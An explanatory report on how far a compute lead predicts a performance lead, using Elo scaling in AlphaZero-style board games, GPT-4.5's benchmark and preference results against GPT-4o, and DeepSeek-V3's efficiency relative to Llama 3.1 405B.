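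In the invented HellaSwag example, A trains on RedPajama and B on C4. If loss is measured on web text, both brackets are zero. If it is measured on code, the first bracket is +15 points and the second is −15. The real gap is zero in both cases, but a forecaster with only the code losses and A's curve would predict a 15-point lead for A.

The second bracket is smaller if the text resembles the benchmark, and averaging over many benchmarks reduces it further. Even then, if each model's error is 3.1 points, as in the study by Huang and colleagues, and the errors are independent, the error in the difference between two models is 4.4 points. On Ai2's fitted curves, a tenfold compute lead was worth about 4 points on average over eight tasks. So when two developers use different data, the error in predicting an average score from loss can be as large as the gap that tenfold compute would produce.

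## Hex and AlphaZero: compute ratios as win rates in games

Researchers can compare two board-game programs by having them play each other, without needing loss or benchmarks. They can train one program with three or ten times the other's compute and count how often it wins.

### The Elo model

The Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players, puts every player on one scale. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, the model predicts an average score per game of

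win probability = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 100 points 64%, 200 points 76%, 400 points 91% and 800 points 99%. This is the same sigmoid that relates loss to accuracy, with one logit equal to about 174 points.

Elo ratings are based on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive number γ for strength. The first player beats the second with probability γ1 / (γ1 + γ2). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a game to a lottery in which each player holds γ tickets and one draw decides the winner. The Elo rating is 400 × log10(γ), so a player with ten times as many tickets is rated 400 points higher.

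With two players, a match score S gives a rating gap of 400 × log10(S / (1 − S)). In a larger pool, the usual method is to find the ratings that make the observed results most likely. Under those ratings, each player's predicted total score equals its actual total. Results determine only the differences between ratings, so one player's rating has to be set by hand.

Rating each player with a single number is a strong assumption, because it means that odds multiply. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1. Real players can break this rule. *CHSM8* (2026), a paper on chess-playing neural networks, rated one of its networks at 1890 from games against the chess engine Stockfish, below two other programs at 2001 and 2021. Those ratings imply that the network would score about 35% and 32% against them, but it scored 57.5% and 56.1%.

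A rating also depends on the choice of opponents. On the chess site Lichess, the largest network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) earned a rating of 2895 against people but a lower one against bots.

### Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. One of them always succeeds, so there are no draws. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and rated some 2,800 snapshots of them. AlphaZero is a DeepMind algorithm in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves and learns only from games against itself.

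For each board size, Jones plotted the best rating any agent reached with a given amount of training compute. Each curve starts flat, because agents with very little compute play no better than random. It then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and flattens again once the agents play perfectly.

On the rising part, every tenfold increase in compute adds about 500 Elo points. A developer with ten times a rival's compute would therefore win 95% of games, and one with three times the compute would be 239 points ahead and win 80%. Jones's rule of thumb is that an agent needs about twice its opponent's compute to win two games in three. At exactly 500 points per tenfold increase, 1.7 times the compute is enough, and an agent with twice the compute wins 70% of games.

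In a toy model Jones suggested, each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as much compute then wins exactly two times in three. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. If one side keeps the best of n independent attempts and the other the best of m, each attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so the first side wins with probability n / (n + m). Each tenfold increase in attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 Elo points, whatever the distribution of scores, provided ties are impossible. Hex agents gained slightly more than this from a tenfold increase in compute.

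The slope was the same on every board size, and only the curve's position changed. Each step up in board size required about 4 times as much compute to improve on random play and about 7 times as much to reach perfect play. Jones could therefore fit one formula to the small boards and use it to predict results on larger ones, with an error that shrank as the fit included more board sizes. Scaling laws are usually used to extrapolate to a larger model on the same task, but this formula also extrapolates to a harder task.

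### Connect Four and Pentago

A straight line of Elo against log compute is a power law in disguise, as Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, point out. Suppose strength grows as a power of training compute:

γ = k × C^α

For two players whose compute differs by a ratio r, the constant k cancels:

Elo difference = 400 × log10(γ1/γ2) = 400 × α × log10(r)

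win probability = r^α / (1 + r^α)

The rating gap depends only on the logarithm of the compute ratio, so the win rate also depends only on the ratio. Under this law, a tenfold compute lead gives the same win rate at any scale, whereas the loss gap it produces under the Chinchilla formula shrinks as both developers use more compute.

Neumann and Gros trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game of lining up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters. They varied the network size, repeated every run with six random seeds, and rated 1,326 agents in Connect Four and 714 in Pentago. In both games, playing strength grew as compute to the power α = 0.55. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute is therefore 10^0.55, or 3.55, times as strong. It wins 3.55 / 4.55, or 78%, of games, a lead of 220 Elo points. With three times the compute, it leads by 105 points and wins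 65% of games. Winning two games in three takes 3.5 times the compute.

These figures assume that both sides choose the best network size for their compute. For networks trained until they stopped improving, strength grew as network size to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago. The best size therefore grows as compute to the power of about 0.63 (0.55 divided by either number), so a side with ten times the compute should train a network about 4.2 times larger.

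To check that the result did not depend on the pool of opponents, Neumann and Gros rated the Connect Four agents again using only games that involved a program with access to perfect play. They weakened this program by varying amounts, because the weakest agents never beat the perfect version and so had no finite rating. The exponent for network size was almost the same.

They calculated an exponent of about 1.3 for Hex, more than twice as high. They could not explain the difference, but suggested it might come from the games themselves or from Jones making networks deeper as well as wider. An exponent measured in one game therefore may not hold in another.

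Loss would have been a poor intermediate step here. On Connect Four positions reached by random moves, larger networks had higher ratings, but their error in predicting the winner fell and then rose with size. A follow-up paper, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (Neumann and Gros, 2024), used positions from the agents' own training games, and on these larger networks had clearly lower errors. As with language models, loss tracked performance only when measured on suitable data.

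### Other games

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compiled the ratings of historical game programs, including chess programs from 1957 to 2019. Ten times the computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 more in Go. The programs used many different algorithms, so some of these gains may have come from better algorithms rather than more computing power.

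In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (October 2026), Zheng, Lyle and colleagues extended the approach to two single-player video games, the space shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. They had every pair of agents play the same 1,024 test levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Elo again rose linearly with log compute, by 241 points for each tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, whereas the raw game score was much harder to extrapolate.

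The table applies the win-rate formula to all of these slopes. Oware, a game of capturing seeds, is a third game from the 2022 study by Neumann and Gros.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Win rate with 3 times the compute | Win rate with 10 times the compute | Compute ratio to win two in three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 80% | 95% | 1.7 |
| Go programs | 246 | 66% | 80% | 3.1 |
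| Chess programs | 242 | 66% | 80% | 3.1 |
| Starpilot | 241 | 66% | 80% | 3.2 |
| Craftax | 224 | 65% | 78% | 3.5 |
| Connect Four, Pentago | 220 | 65% | 78% | 3.5 |
| Oware | 148 | 60% | 70% | 6.5 |

Most of the slopes fall between 220 and 250, but this agreement may be a coincidence, since the studies counted different kinds of compute.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their forecasts by fitting the lines to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP and checking the predictions against larger runs. The predictions for 10^18 FLOP were off by 41 and 45 points. At 10^19 FLOP both were about 80 points too high, equivalent to 11 percentage points of win rate. The errors matter more for the gap between two agents. When the team used its own rule for choosing the network size, going from 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP added 210 points in Starpilot but only 123 in Craftax. A tenfold lead at the top of the Craftax range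 therefore gave a 67% win rate, rather than the 78% the fitted line implies.

### Where the relation stops

More compute can't improve on perfect play. The largest Connect Four agents came within 10 Elo points of a program that plays perfectly, so that program would score only about 51% against them. Against a rival at this level, a tenfold compute lead adds almost nothing to the win rate.

Draws can impose a limit earlier. In the follow-up by Neumann and Gros, about half of the Checkers games between AlphaZero agents were draws. If that share stayed the same against a much stronger opponent, the opponent could win all the rest and still score only 75%, a lead of 191 points. Draws also make a rating gap harder to interpret, because a score of 78% in 100 games could mean 78 wins and 22 losses or 56 wins and 44 draws.

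The straight line describes the best agent at each compute budget, whereas a single network eventually levels off as it trains for longer. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) reports that during a further 9.2 hours of training late in one run, the average rating was only 3 points higher in the second half than in the first. A developer that used its extra compute to keep training the same network would therefore gain much less than the formula predicts.

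A larger network can even play worse. In the follow-up, ratings in Checkers and Oware rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with different training settings achieved higher ratings. Neumann and Gros attribute the decline to rules that remove pieces from the board. Many games therefore pass through the same few nearly empty positions, which become common in the training data. In Oware, larger networks were more accurate on these late positions and less accurate on opening positions. The largest network became more accurate on openings during training and then lost some of that accuracy. Better accuracy on late positions doesn't make up for this, because a search can solve most of them anyway, while opening mistakes are damaging.

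They propose that the correct value of an opening position keeps changing as the agents improve, while the value of a late position stays fixed and is easier to retain. This explanation is incomplete, since removing the late turns from the training data did not solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues saw a temporary reversal in Craftax, where a larger network was ahead at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. They suspect that the agents were switching from fighting to finding the way into a dungeon, a skill that required more practice but not a larger network.

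Even where the power law holds, the lead may not show against a fixed opponent. Fogelson and colleagues note that strength can keep growing while a win rate can't exceed 100%. Suppose a rival's program is 800 Elo points above the best human player and the leader's is 1,020 points above. The leader's program beats the rival's 78% of the time, but against the human it scores 99.7% and the rival's scores 99.0%. The compute lead therefore hardly matters if the task is to beat people, though it does matter if the programs compete with each other. A saturated benchmark hides differences between models in the same way.

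### What language models lack

Games have rules that determine the winner. Most uses of language models don't, so comparisons rely on benchmarks or on human preference votes, which also reflect taste. Some tasks do allow contests with an objective winner. Liu and colleagues rated coding agents on 14 open-ended problems that a program can score, such as making code run faster. But they varied the number of tokens each agent used while working, not the compute used to train its model. The agents often gained more than 400 rating points per tenfold increase in tokens at first, but less than 400 at the largest budgets.

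Each AlphaZero study also used a single recipe. When recipes differ, the program trained with less compute can be the stronger one. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a program for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, that was much stronger than an earlier program although its reinforcement learning had about 1/500 of the compute cost. At the Connect Four slope, a program with 1/500 of its opponent's compute should lose 97% of its games. Rival AI companies use different recipes and keep many of the details secret.

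AlphaZero agents generate their own training data, so more compute brings more games, and the games get harder as the agents improve. Pretraining depends on human-written text, which a developer can run short of. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is closer to self-play, but the problems do not automatically get harder as the model improves.

Neumann and Gros gave every agent the same number of search steps per move in their main results. Jones found that agents could make up for less training compute by searching longer during play. Language models can likewise use more tokens for reasoning, and a comparison of two finished products may not hold the number of tokens equal.

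## GPT-4.5: a large pretraining increase measured by benchmarks and human preference

On 27 February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a language model that used far more pretraining compute than GPT-4 and was not trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) compares its benchmark scores with those of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and reports how often human testers preferred its answers. These results are rare evidence of the effect of a large compute increase at a leading company.

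### How firm is the tenfold figure?

GPT-4.5 is usually described as having taken ten times as much compute as GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published a FLOP count for either model, and its own wording is loose. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) says the model improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency by more than 10x", which literally describes efficiency rather than the amount of compute. Mark Chen, then the company's chief research officer, told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that GPT-4.5 was the point at the "next order of magnitude", but he counted efficiency improvements along with compute when he explained the name. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect saying that the team was "aiming for another 10x jump" and had to train across several clusters because no single one was large enough.

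Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision. Assuming OpenAI achieved 40% of that, the run took between 1.2 × 10^26 and 5.7 × 10^26 FLOP. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* estimates 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, based on reports of its size, training data and hardware. On these estimates, GPT-4.5 used about 5 to 23 times as much compute as GPT-4, which is consistent with a tenfold increase but also with a sixfold or fifteenfold one.

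Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o is 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, much the same as GPT-4. So GPT-4.5 probably had roughly a tenfold compute lead over GPT-4o too, although the ranges for the two models allow ratios from about 2.5 to 57.

### Checking the loss

A tenfold increase over GPT-4's estimated compute should lower loss by 0.027 nats on the refitted Chinchilla curve, or by 0.038 nats with DeepMind's original parameters. On the refitted curve, a fivefold increase should lower loss by 0.020 nats and a 23-fold increase by 0.035 nats.

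The loss series that Pachocki published in November 2026 includes both models and was measured on OpenAI's own code. thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, whereas GPT-4.5 scored about the same as the more recent GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5, the model with the large compute increase, had clearly lower loss during a period when OpenAI's pretraining loss otherwise hardly changed.

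That is what the first step of the method predicts. The trend line that Cotra and Denain fitted to the series falls by only about 0.022 nats a year up to early 2026, so a drop of 0.027 to 0.038 nats would equal 15 to 21 months of ordinary progress, and one would expect to see it on the chart. (The comparison is rough, since the Chinchilla constants come from general text and a different tokenizer.)

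The series can't test the exponent, though. OpenAI plotted loss against date, and Raschka wrote that he would still love to see it plotted against training FLOP. Even with FLOP counts, two losses could not determine a floor, a scale and an exponent. thezvi also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. Suppose a model had a loss of 0.6 nats per token and a new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens for the same code (both numbers are invented). With no change in the model's predictions, the loss per token would rise by 0.03 nats, as much as the gap in question.

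OpenAI also did not hold the recipe constant. Some changes made partway through the run helped more than expected, according to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by the team.

### Benchmark gaps from 4 to 50 points

The scores in this table come from the launch post, except for the PersonQA score, which comes from the system card. The logit column corrects GPQA and MMMLU for guessing. The last column shows scores for o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, at its high effort setting.

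| Benchmark | Content | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | Gap in points | Gap in logits | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Facts about people | 78% | 28% | 50 | 2.2 | – |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 36.7% | 9.3% | 27.4 | 1.7 | 87.3% |
| SimpleQA | Short, hard factual questions | 62.5% | 38.2% | 24.3 | 1.0 | 15.0% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 71.4% | 53.6% | 17.8 | 1.0 | 79.7% |
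| SWE-Lancer Diamond | Freelance programming jobs | 32.6% | 23.3% | 9.3 | 0.5 | 10.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 38.0% | 30.7% | 7.3 | 0.3 | 61.0% |
| MMMU | Questions with images | 74.4% | 69.1% | 5.3 | 0.3 | – |
| MMMLU | MMLU in other languages | 85.1% | 81.5% | 3.6 | 0.3 | 81.1% |

The gain of 3.6 points on MMMLU is small partly because GPT-4o already scored 81.5%, and from there even a gain of one logit would have added only 10 points. Errors in the answer key could also hide part of the improvement. If they limited the highest achievable score to 90%, the same 3.6 points would be worth 0.6 logits instead of 0.3.

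But position can't be the whole story, because the coding tests were not near a ceiling. From GPT-4o's 30.7% on SWE-bench Verified, one logit would have added 24 points, and GPT-4.5 gained 7. On AIME, where GPT-4o was still near the bottom, one logit would have added only about 12 points, and GPT-4.5 gained 27. (AIME 2024 has just 30 problems, so scores on it are noisy. For a single attempt at each problem, the standard error at 36.7% is almost 9 points.)

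The type of task seems to matter at least as much. The two tests of recall show large gains in both points and logits, which makes sense if a bigger model stores more of the facts in its training text. More recent training text probably doesn't explain these gains, since Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* gives the model's knowledge cutoff as October 2023, months before GPT-4o came out. GPT-4.5 also gave false answers to 37.1% of SimpleQA questions, down from GPT-4o's 61.8%, because it knew more and not because it was more cautious. Its correct and incorrect answers add up to 99.6%, so it almost never declined a question.

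Fixing bugs takes many steps, and training after pretraining apparently matters more for it than stored knowledge. o3-mini scored 61% on SWE-bench Verified and 15% on SimpleQA, the reverse of GPT-4.5's pattern. However, GPT-4.5 scored three times as high as o3-mini on SWE-Lancer, which doesn't fit this explanation.

### GPT-4o is not GPT-4

None of these gaps isolates the effect of compute. GPT-4o came out 14 months after GPT-4 and benefited from better methods. tmychow estimates that GPT-4o and its contemporaries were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, with comparable or better performance. GPT-4 scored 41.4% on GPQA in Meta's 2024 comparison, 30 points below GPT-4.5. OpenAI had already gained 12 of those points with GPT-4o, which probably took about as much compute as GPT-4. Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o therefore gives a better estimate of what the extra compute did than comparing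 it with GPT-4, which exaggerates the effect. But OpenAI also changed the post-training of GPT-4.5, using new techniques that draw on data from smaller models.

To estimate the effect of compute alone, tmychow fitted benchmark scores against pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters, which Meta released within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 matched or beat the scores predicted by extending this trend. This direct prediction extrapolates to about seven times the compute of the largest Llama model. Chen likewise said that OpenAI was seeing "the same returns" as before, judged against projections from its earlier models, but the company did not publish those projections. A reader of tmychow's post pointed out that post-training has become more effective over time, and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks people report, and that nobody outside OpenAI can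 separate this from the effect of pretraining without the base models.

GPT-4.5 gained 4 to 27 points on the launch benchmarks, about what a tenfold lead in compute would produce on sigmoids of varying steepness. So its scores don't support the popular verdict that scaling had failed. The disappointment had more to do with what else was available by then.

### Win rates of 57% to 63%

OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 57.0% and 63.2% of queries in three categories. These rates correspond to Elo leads of 48, 49 and 94 points. In his interview, Chen gave rounder figures of about 60% for everyday use and almost 70% for productivity and knowledge work. The rounding makes a large difference to the implied lead, since a rate of 70% would correspond to 147 points.

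A tenfold compute lead gave an advantage of 220 Elo points in Connect Four and 500 in Hex. If a tenfold compute lead explained all of GPT-4.5's human preference gap, the exponent linking strength to compute would be 0.12 to 0.23, compared with 0.55 in Connect Four.

It would be a mistake to conclude that the better model was barely better. Suppose voters care only about correctness and toss a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. If the two models answer correctly with frequencies a and b, the first model's win rate is

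win rate = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

whether or not they tend to miss the same questions. The 24-point gap on SimpleQA would then give a win rate of 62%, and the 3.6-point gap on MMMLU one of 52%. Run backwards, OpenAI's published win rates correspond to accuracy gaps of 14 to 26 points, well within the range of the benchmark table.

The same formula shows how easy prompts shrink rating gaps. If GPT-4o answered 90% of people's questions correctly, a model that never made a mistake would win only 55% of votes, a lead of 35 Elo points. A board game player can keep raising its win rate as it gets stronger, but a chatbot can improve on a correct answer to an easy question only in style. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* says the differences between the latest models are so hard to feel that enthusiasts may persuade themselves of improvements that aren't there.

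### What the Arena rating adds

The best-known public source of such votes is Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena. Anyone can submit a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into ratings. In mid-2025, AI Stats, which collects benchmark results, listed GPT-4.5 fourth of 76 models, with an Arena text rating of 1434. If Arena voters had the same preferences as OpenAI's testers, GPT-4o's rating would have been about 1340 to 1386.

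On the same page, GPT-4.5 ranked 34th of 38 models on AIME 2024 and 20th of 26 on Aider Polyglot, a test of code editing. The lists cover different sets of models, but the contrast is too large for that to explain. By mid-2025, many models were better at mathematics and code, but people still preferred GPT-4.5's answers to those of almost any other model.

Style is surely part of the reason. OpenAI advertised the model's warmth and "EQ", and its launch post compares two models' replies to a message from someone who has just failed a test. GPT-4.5 offers three sentences of sympathy and asks whether the person wants to talk or be distracted, while the other model gives a numbered list of six suggestions. Neither answer is wrong, so people voting between them would only be expressing their taste.

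Length and formatting can sway votes in the same way. A leaderboard can try to correct for this by adding style to the rating model:

log-odds of a vote = (θ1 − θ2) + β × (difference in style)

where θ is a model's strength and the style term covers such things as answer length and the number of headings or lists. The fit then estimates how much votes depend on style and removes that part from the ratings. The correction has its own bias. If better answers really do tend to be longer, because they explain more, controlling for length takes away some of the credit they deserve.

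Developers can also choose which models to enter. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Chatbot Arena let a small group of companies test several private variants of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, trying ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points, more than the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o in OpenAI's own tests. The researchers also found gains when they entered multiple variants in the real Arena, even when the variants were identical or nearly identical. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) quotes another finding from the same study: the Arena showed proprietary models to voters more often than open ones, so the developers of proprietary models collected more data on what Arena voters like.

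Most of a 100-point gain from choosing the best of ten variants would have to reflect real differences in what voters prefer. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain that large implies that the variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points. With a few thousand votes per variant, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of less than 10. Most of the gain would therefore remain if people voted again on the chosen variant. A defender of the leaderboard can fairly call this product development, but it still inflates the apparent advantage from compute, because a company that tunes ten variants to Arena voters can gain as many points as it might from a much larger training run.

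Selective submission could have helped or hurt GPT-4.5's relative standing. Meta, Google and Amazon were the key beneficiaries in the study's data, so the practice may have raised the scores of GPT-4.5's rivals rather than its own.

### How reasoning models overtook it

*OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* recounts that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks". OpenAI's o3-mini, which tmychow describes as 50 times cheaper, was already ahead by 51 points on AIME, 23 on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on GPQA. The research organisation METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 30 minutes long. Its results were between those of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The original system card stated that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", but OpenAI deleted the line within hours, according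 to Fortune (2025).

GPT-4.5 was also expensive, at 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o according to Fortune. OpenAI said from the start that it might not keep offering the model to outside developers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would stop offering GPT-4.5 to developers, and AI Stats dates the withdrawal to 14 July 2025.

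GPT-5 followed on 7 August, with reasoning built in. OpenAI reported that it scored 88% on Aider Polyglot, compared with 44.9% for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 very likely used less training compute, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. New reasoning methods then allowed them to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining compute. In Epoch AI's example, a model that costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched, using reasoning methods, by one that costs $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train.

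Epoch AI calls the factor of ten a rough estimate that varies by benchmark, and the table supports this. Reasoning training helped far more than a tenfold increase in pretraining on AIME, but it did not improve o3-mini's recall of facts. OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training and kept the model's pretraining advantage. Epoch AI thinks this would have taken too much time and too many experiments on such a large model, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding.

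Open-weight models showed the same pattern. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal loss, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. At a fixed loss, scores still rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this figure applies to closed models. If it does, a rival whose base model is no better than last year's can still make about half of a normal year's progress, and a lead in pretraining compute has to be large to offset being a year behind in post-training.

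## DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B: a tenfold compute gap without the predicted loss gap

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of its Llama 3 models, in July 2024. Five months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which used less than a tenth as much training compute and scored higher on most benchmarks. Both companies published their model's size and number of training tokens, so this compute ratio is much more certain than the one for GPT-4.5.

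Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters on every token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. One more expert is always active. Only the active parameters count towards training compute.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 405 billion | 671 billion |
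| Active parameters per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Training compute (6 × active parameters × tokens) | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

The compute ratio is 11.5. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining, which allows a rough check of the estimate for DeepSeek-V3's compute. The estimate implies 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, about a third of what an H100 can do at 16-bit precision, so it is plausible.

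### The prediction and the result

If V3 is treated as a dense 37-billion-parameter model, the refitted Chinchilla formula gives a loss of 1.893 nats for Llama and 1.951 for V3 at these sizes. The gap is 0.058 nats, or 0.060 with DeepMind's original parameters. Part of it arises because V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, which would be heavy overtraining for a dense model. If both developers had trained compute-optimally, the gap would be 0.041 nats. At 4.2 bytes per token, the average in the dataset that Kaplan and colleagues used, the predicted gap of 0.041 to 0.058 nats is 0.014 to 0.020 bits per byte. On the curves that Ai2 fitted, a tenfold compute lead corresponded to 2 to 7 benchmark points.

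DeepSeek tested the base models itself, using the same settings for each. It measured loss on the test portion of the Pile, a mixed text collection. The table also includes Qwen2.5 72B, a dense model from Alibaba.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pile, bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.542 | 0.548 | 0.638 |
| MMLU | 84.4 | 87.1 | 85.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 52.8 | 64.4 | 58.3 |
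| HellaSwag | 89.2 | 88.9 | 84.8 |
| TriviaQA | 82.7 | 82.9 | 71.9 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 56.8 | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.9 | 65.2 | 53.0 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 49.0 | 61.6 | 54.4 |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 72.5 | 90.1 | 89.2 |

Llama had the lower loss, but only by 0.006 bits per byte, less than half of even the smaller prediction. Of the 31 benchmarks in DeepSeek's full comparison, V3 scored higher on 20 and lower on 5. The other 6 were ties by DeepSeek's rule, which ignores differences of up to 0.3 points. V3 led on all nine code and mathematics tests, while the English tests were more even, with seven wins, four ties and four losses for V3.

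Qwen's loss was 0.096 bits per byte higher than Llama's, sixteen times the gap between Llama and V3. Yet by the same rule, Qwen scored higher than Llama on 14 benchmarks, lower on 14 and level on 3. It did well on exams and mathematics and badly on trivia. DeepSeek's older model, V2, had a lower loss (0.606) than Qwen but scored almost 7 points less on MMLU. Ranking these models by Pile loss would have given the wrong order on many benchmarks.

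### Solving for the recipe's efficiency

Effective compute offers a way to keep the scaling law. It replaces C with mC, where m is the recipe's relative efficiency:

L = E + k × (mC)^(−γ)

Let Meta's recipe be the reference, with m = 1. If the two models had exactly the same loss, their effective compute would be equal too, so

m × 3.3 × 10^24 = 3.8 × 10^25

and DeepSeek's recipe would be 11.5 times as efficient. This answer doesn't depend on E, k or γ. The small remaining difference in loss makes m smaller, and calculating how much smaller requires a slope:

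m = 11.5 × (Llama's reducible loss / V3's reducible loss)^(1/γ)

DeepSeek's report contains enough data to estimate a rough slope on the Pile. One of its test models, with 20.9 billion active parameters and 578 billion training tokens, used 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP and reached 0.652 bits per byte. V3 used 45 times as much compute and reached 0.548. A power law without a floor through these two points has an exponent of 0.046. By that fit, V3 would have needed 1.27 times its compute to match Llama, so m is about 9.

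This slope is probably too steep, because it includes the effect of anything else that DeepSeek improved between the two runs. On the flatter refitted Chinchilla curve, closing a gap of 0.006 bits per byte takes 3.2 times the compute, so m is only about 3.6. The recipe was several times as efficient under either assumption, but two losses aren't enough to estimate m more precisely.

Measuring loss on a different text would also change m, since a company that trains on more code gets a larger m on code and a smaller one on novels. The choice of benchmark matters too, since m is more than 11.5 on MMLU, where V3 scored higher, but less than 11.5 on RACE-High.

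One of DeepSeek's experiments shows how large this effect can be. During training, V3 predicts the next two tokens instead of just one. When DeepSeek added this technique to a test model with 229 billion parameters, loss on the Pile fell only from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte, while the HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%. The technique may therefore add a lot to m when m is measured by programming performance, even though it adds almost nothing when m is measured by loss.

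### Where the efficiency came from

Sparse experts are the most obvious candidate explanation for the missing loss gap. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure how much more compute a dense model needs to reach the same loss as a mixture-of-experts model. As a test, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The final losses were within about 0.01 of each other, and the sparse model had a slightly higher average benchmark score (45.5 against 44.0) while using less than a seventh of the compute.

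Their fitted formula gives a roughly 12-fold advantage for V3's design and compute, enough to explain the whole difference. But they fitted it to runs of at most 3 × 10^20 FLOP, about 10,000 times less than V3 used. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates only a twofold gain from sparse experts, based on earlier literature. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta chose a dense model over one with sparse experts because it expected training to be more stable.

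Better data is another possible explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the public model recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They compared benchmark scores instead of loss because the datasets differed. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the oldest dataset to the newest helped as much as using 12 times more compute, while switching from the oldest model recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times more.

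DeepSeek raised the share of mathematics and code in V3's training data over V2's, which fits the pattern of its scores. However, Meta also filtered its data heavily, and devoted 25% of its tokens to mathematics and reasoning and 17% to code. Nobody outside the companies can retrain each model on the other's data. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

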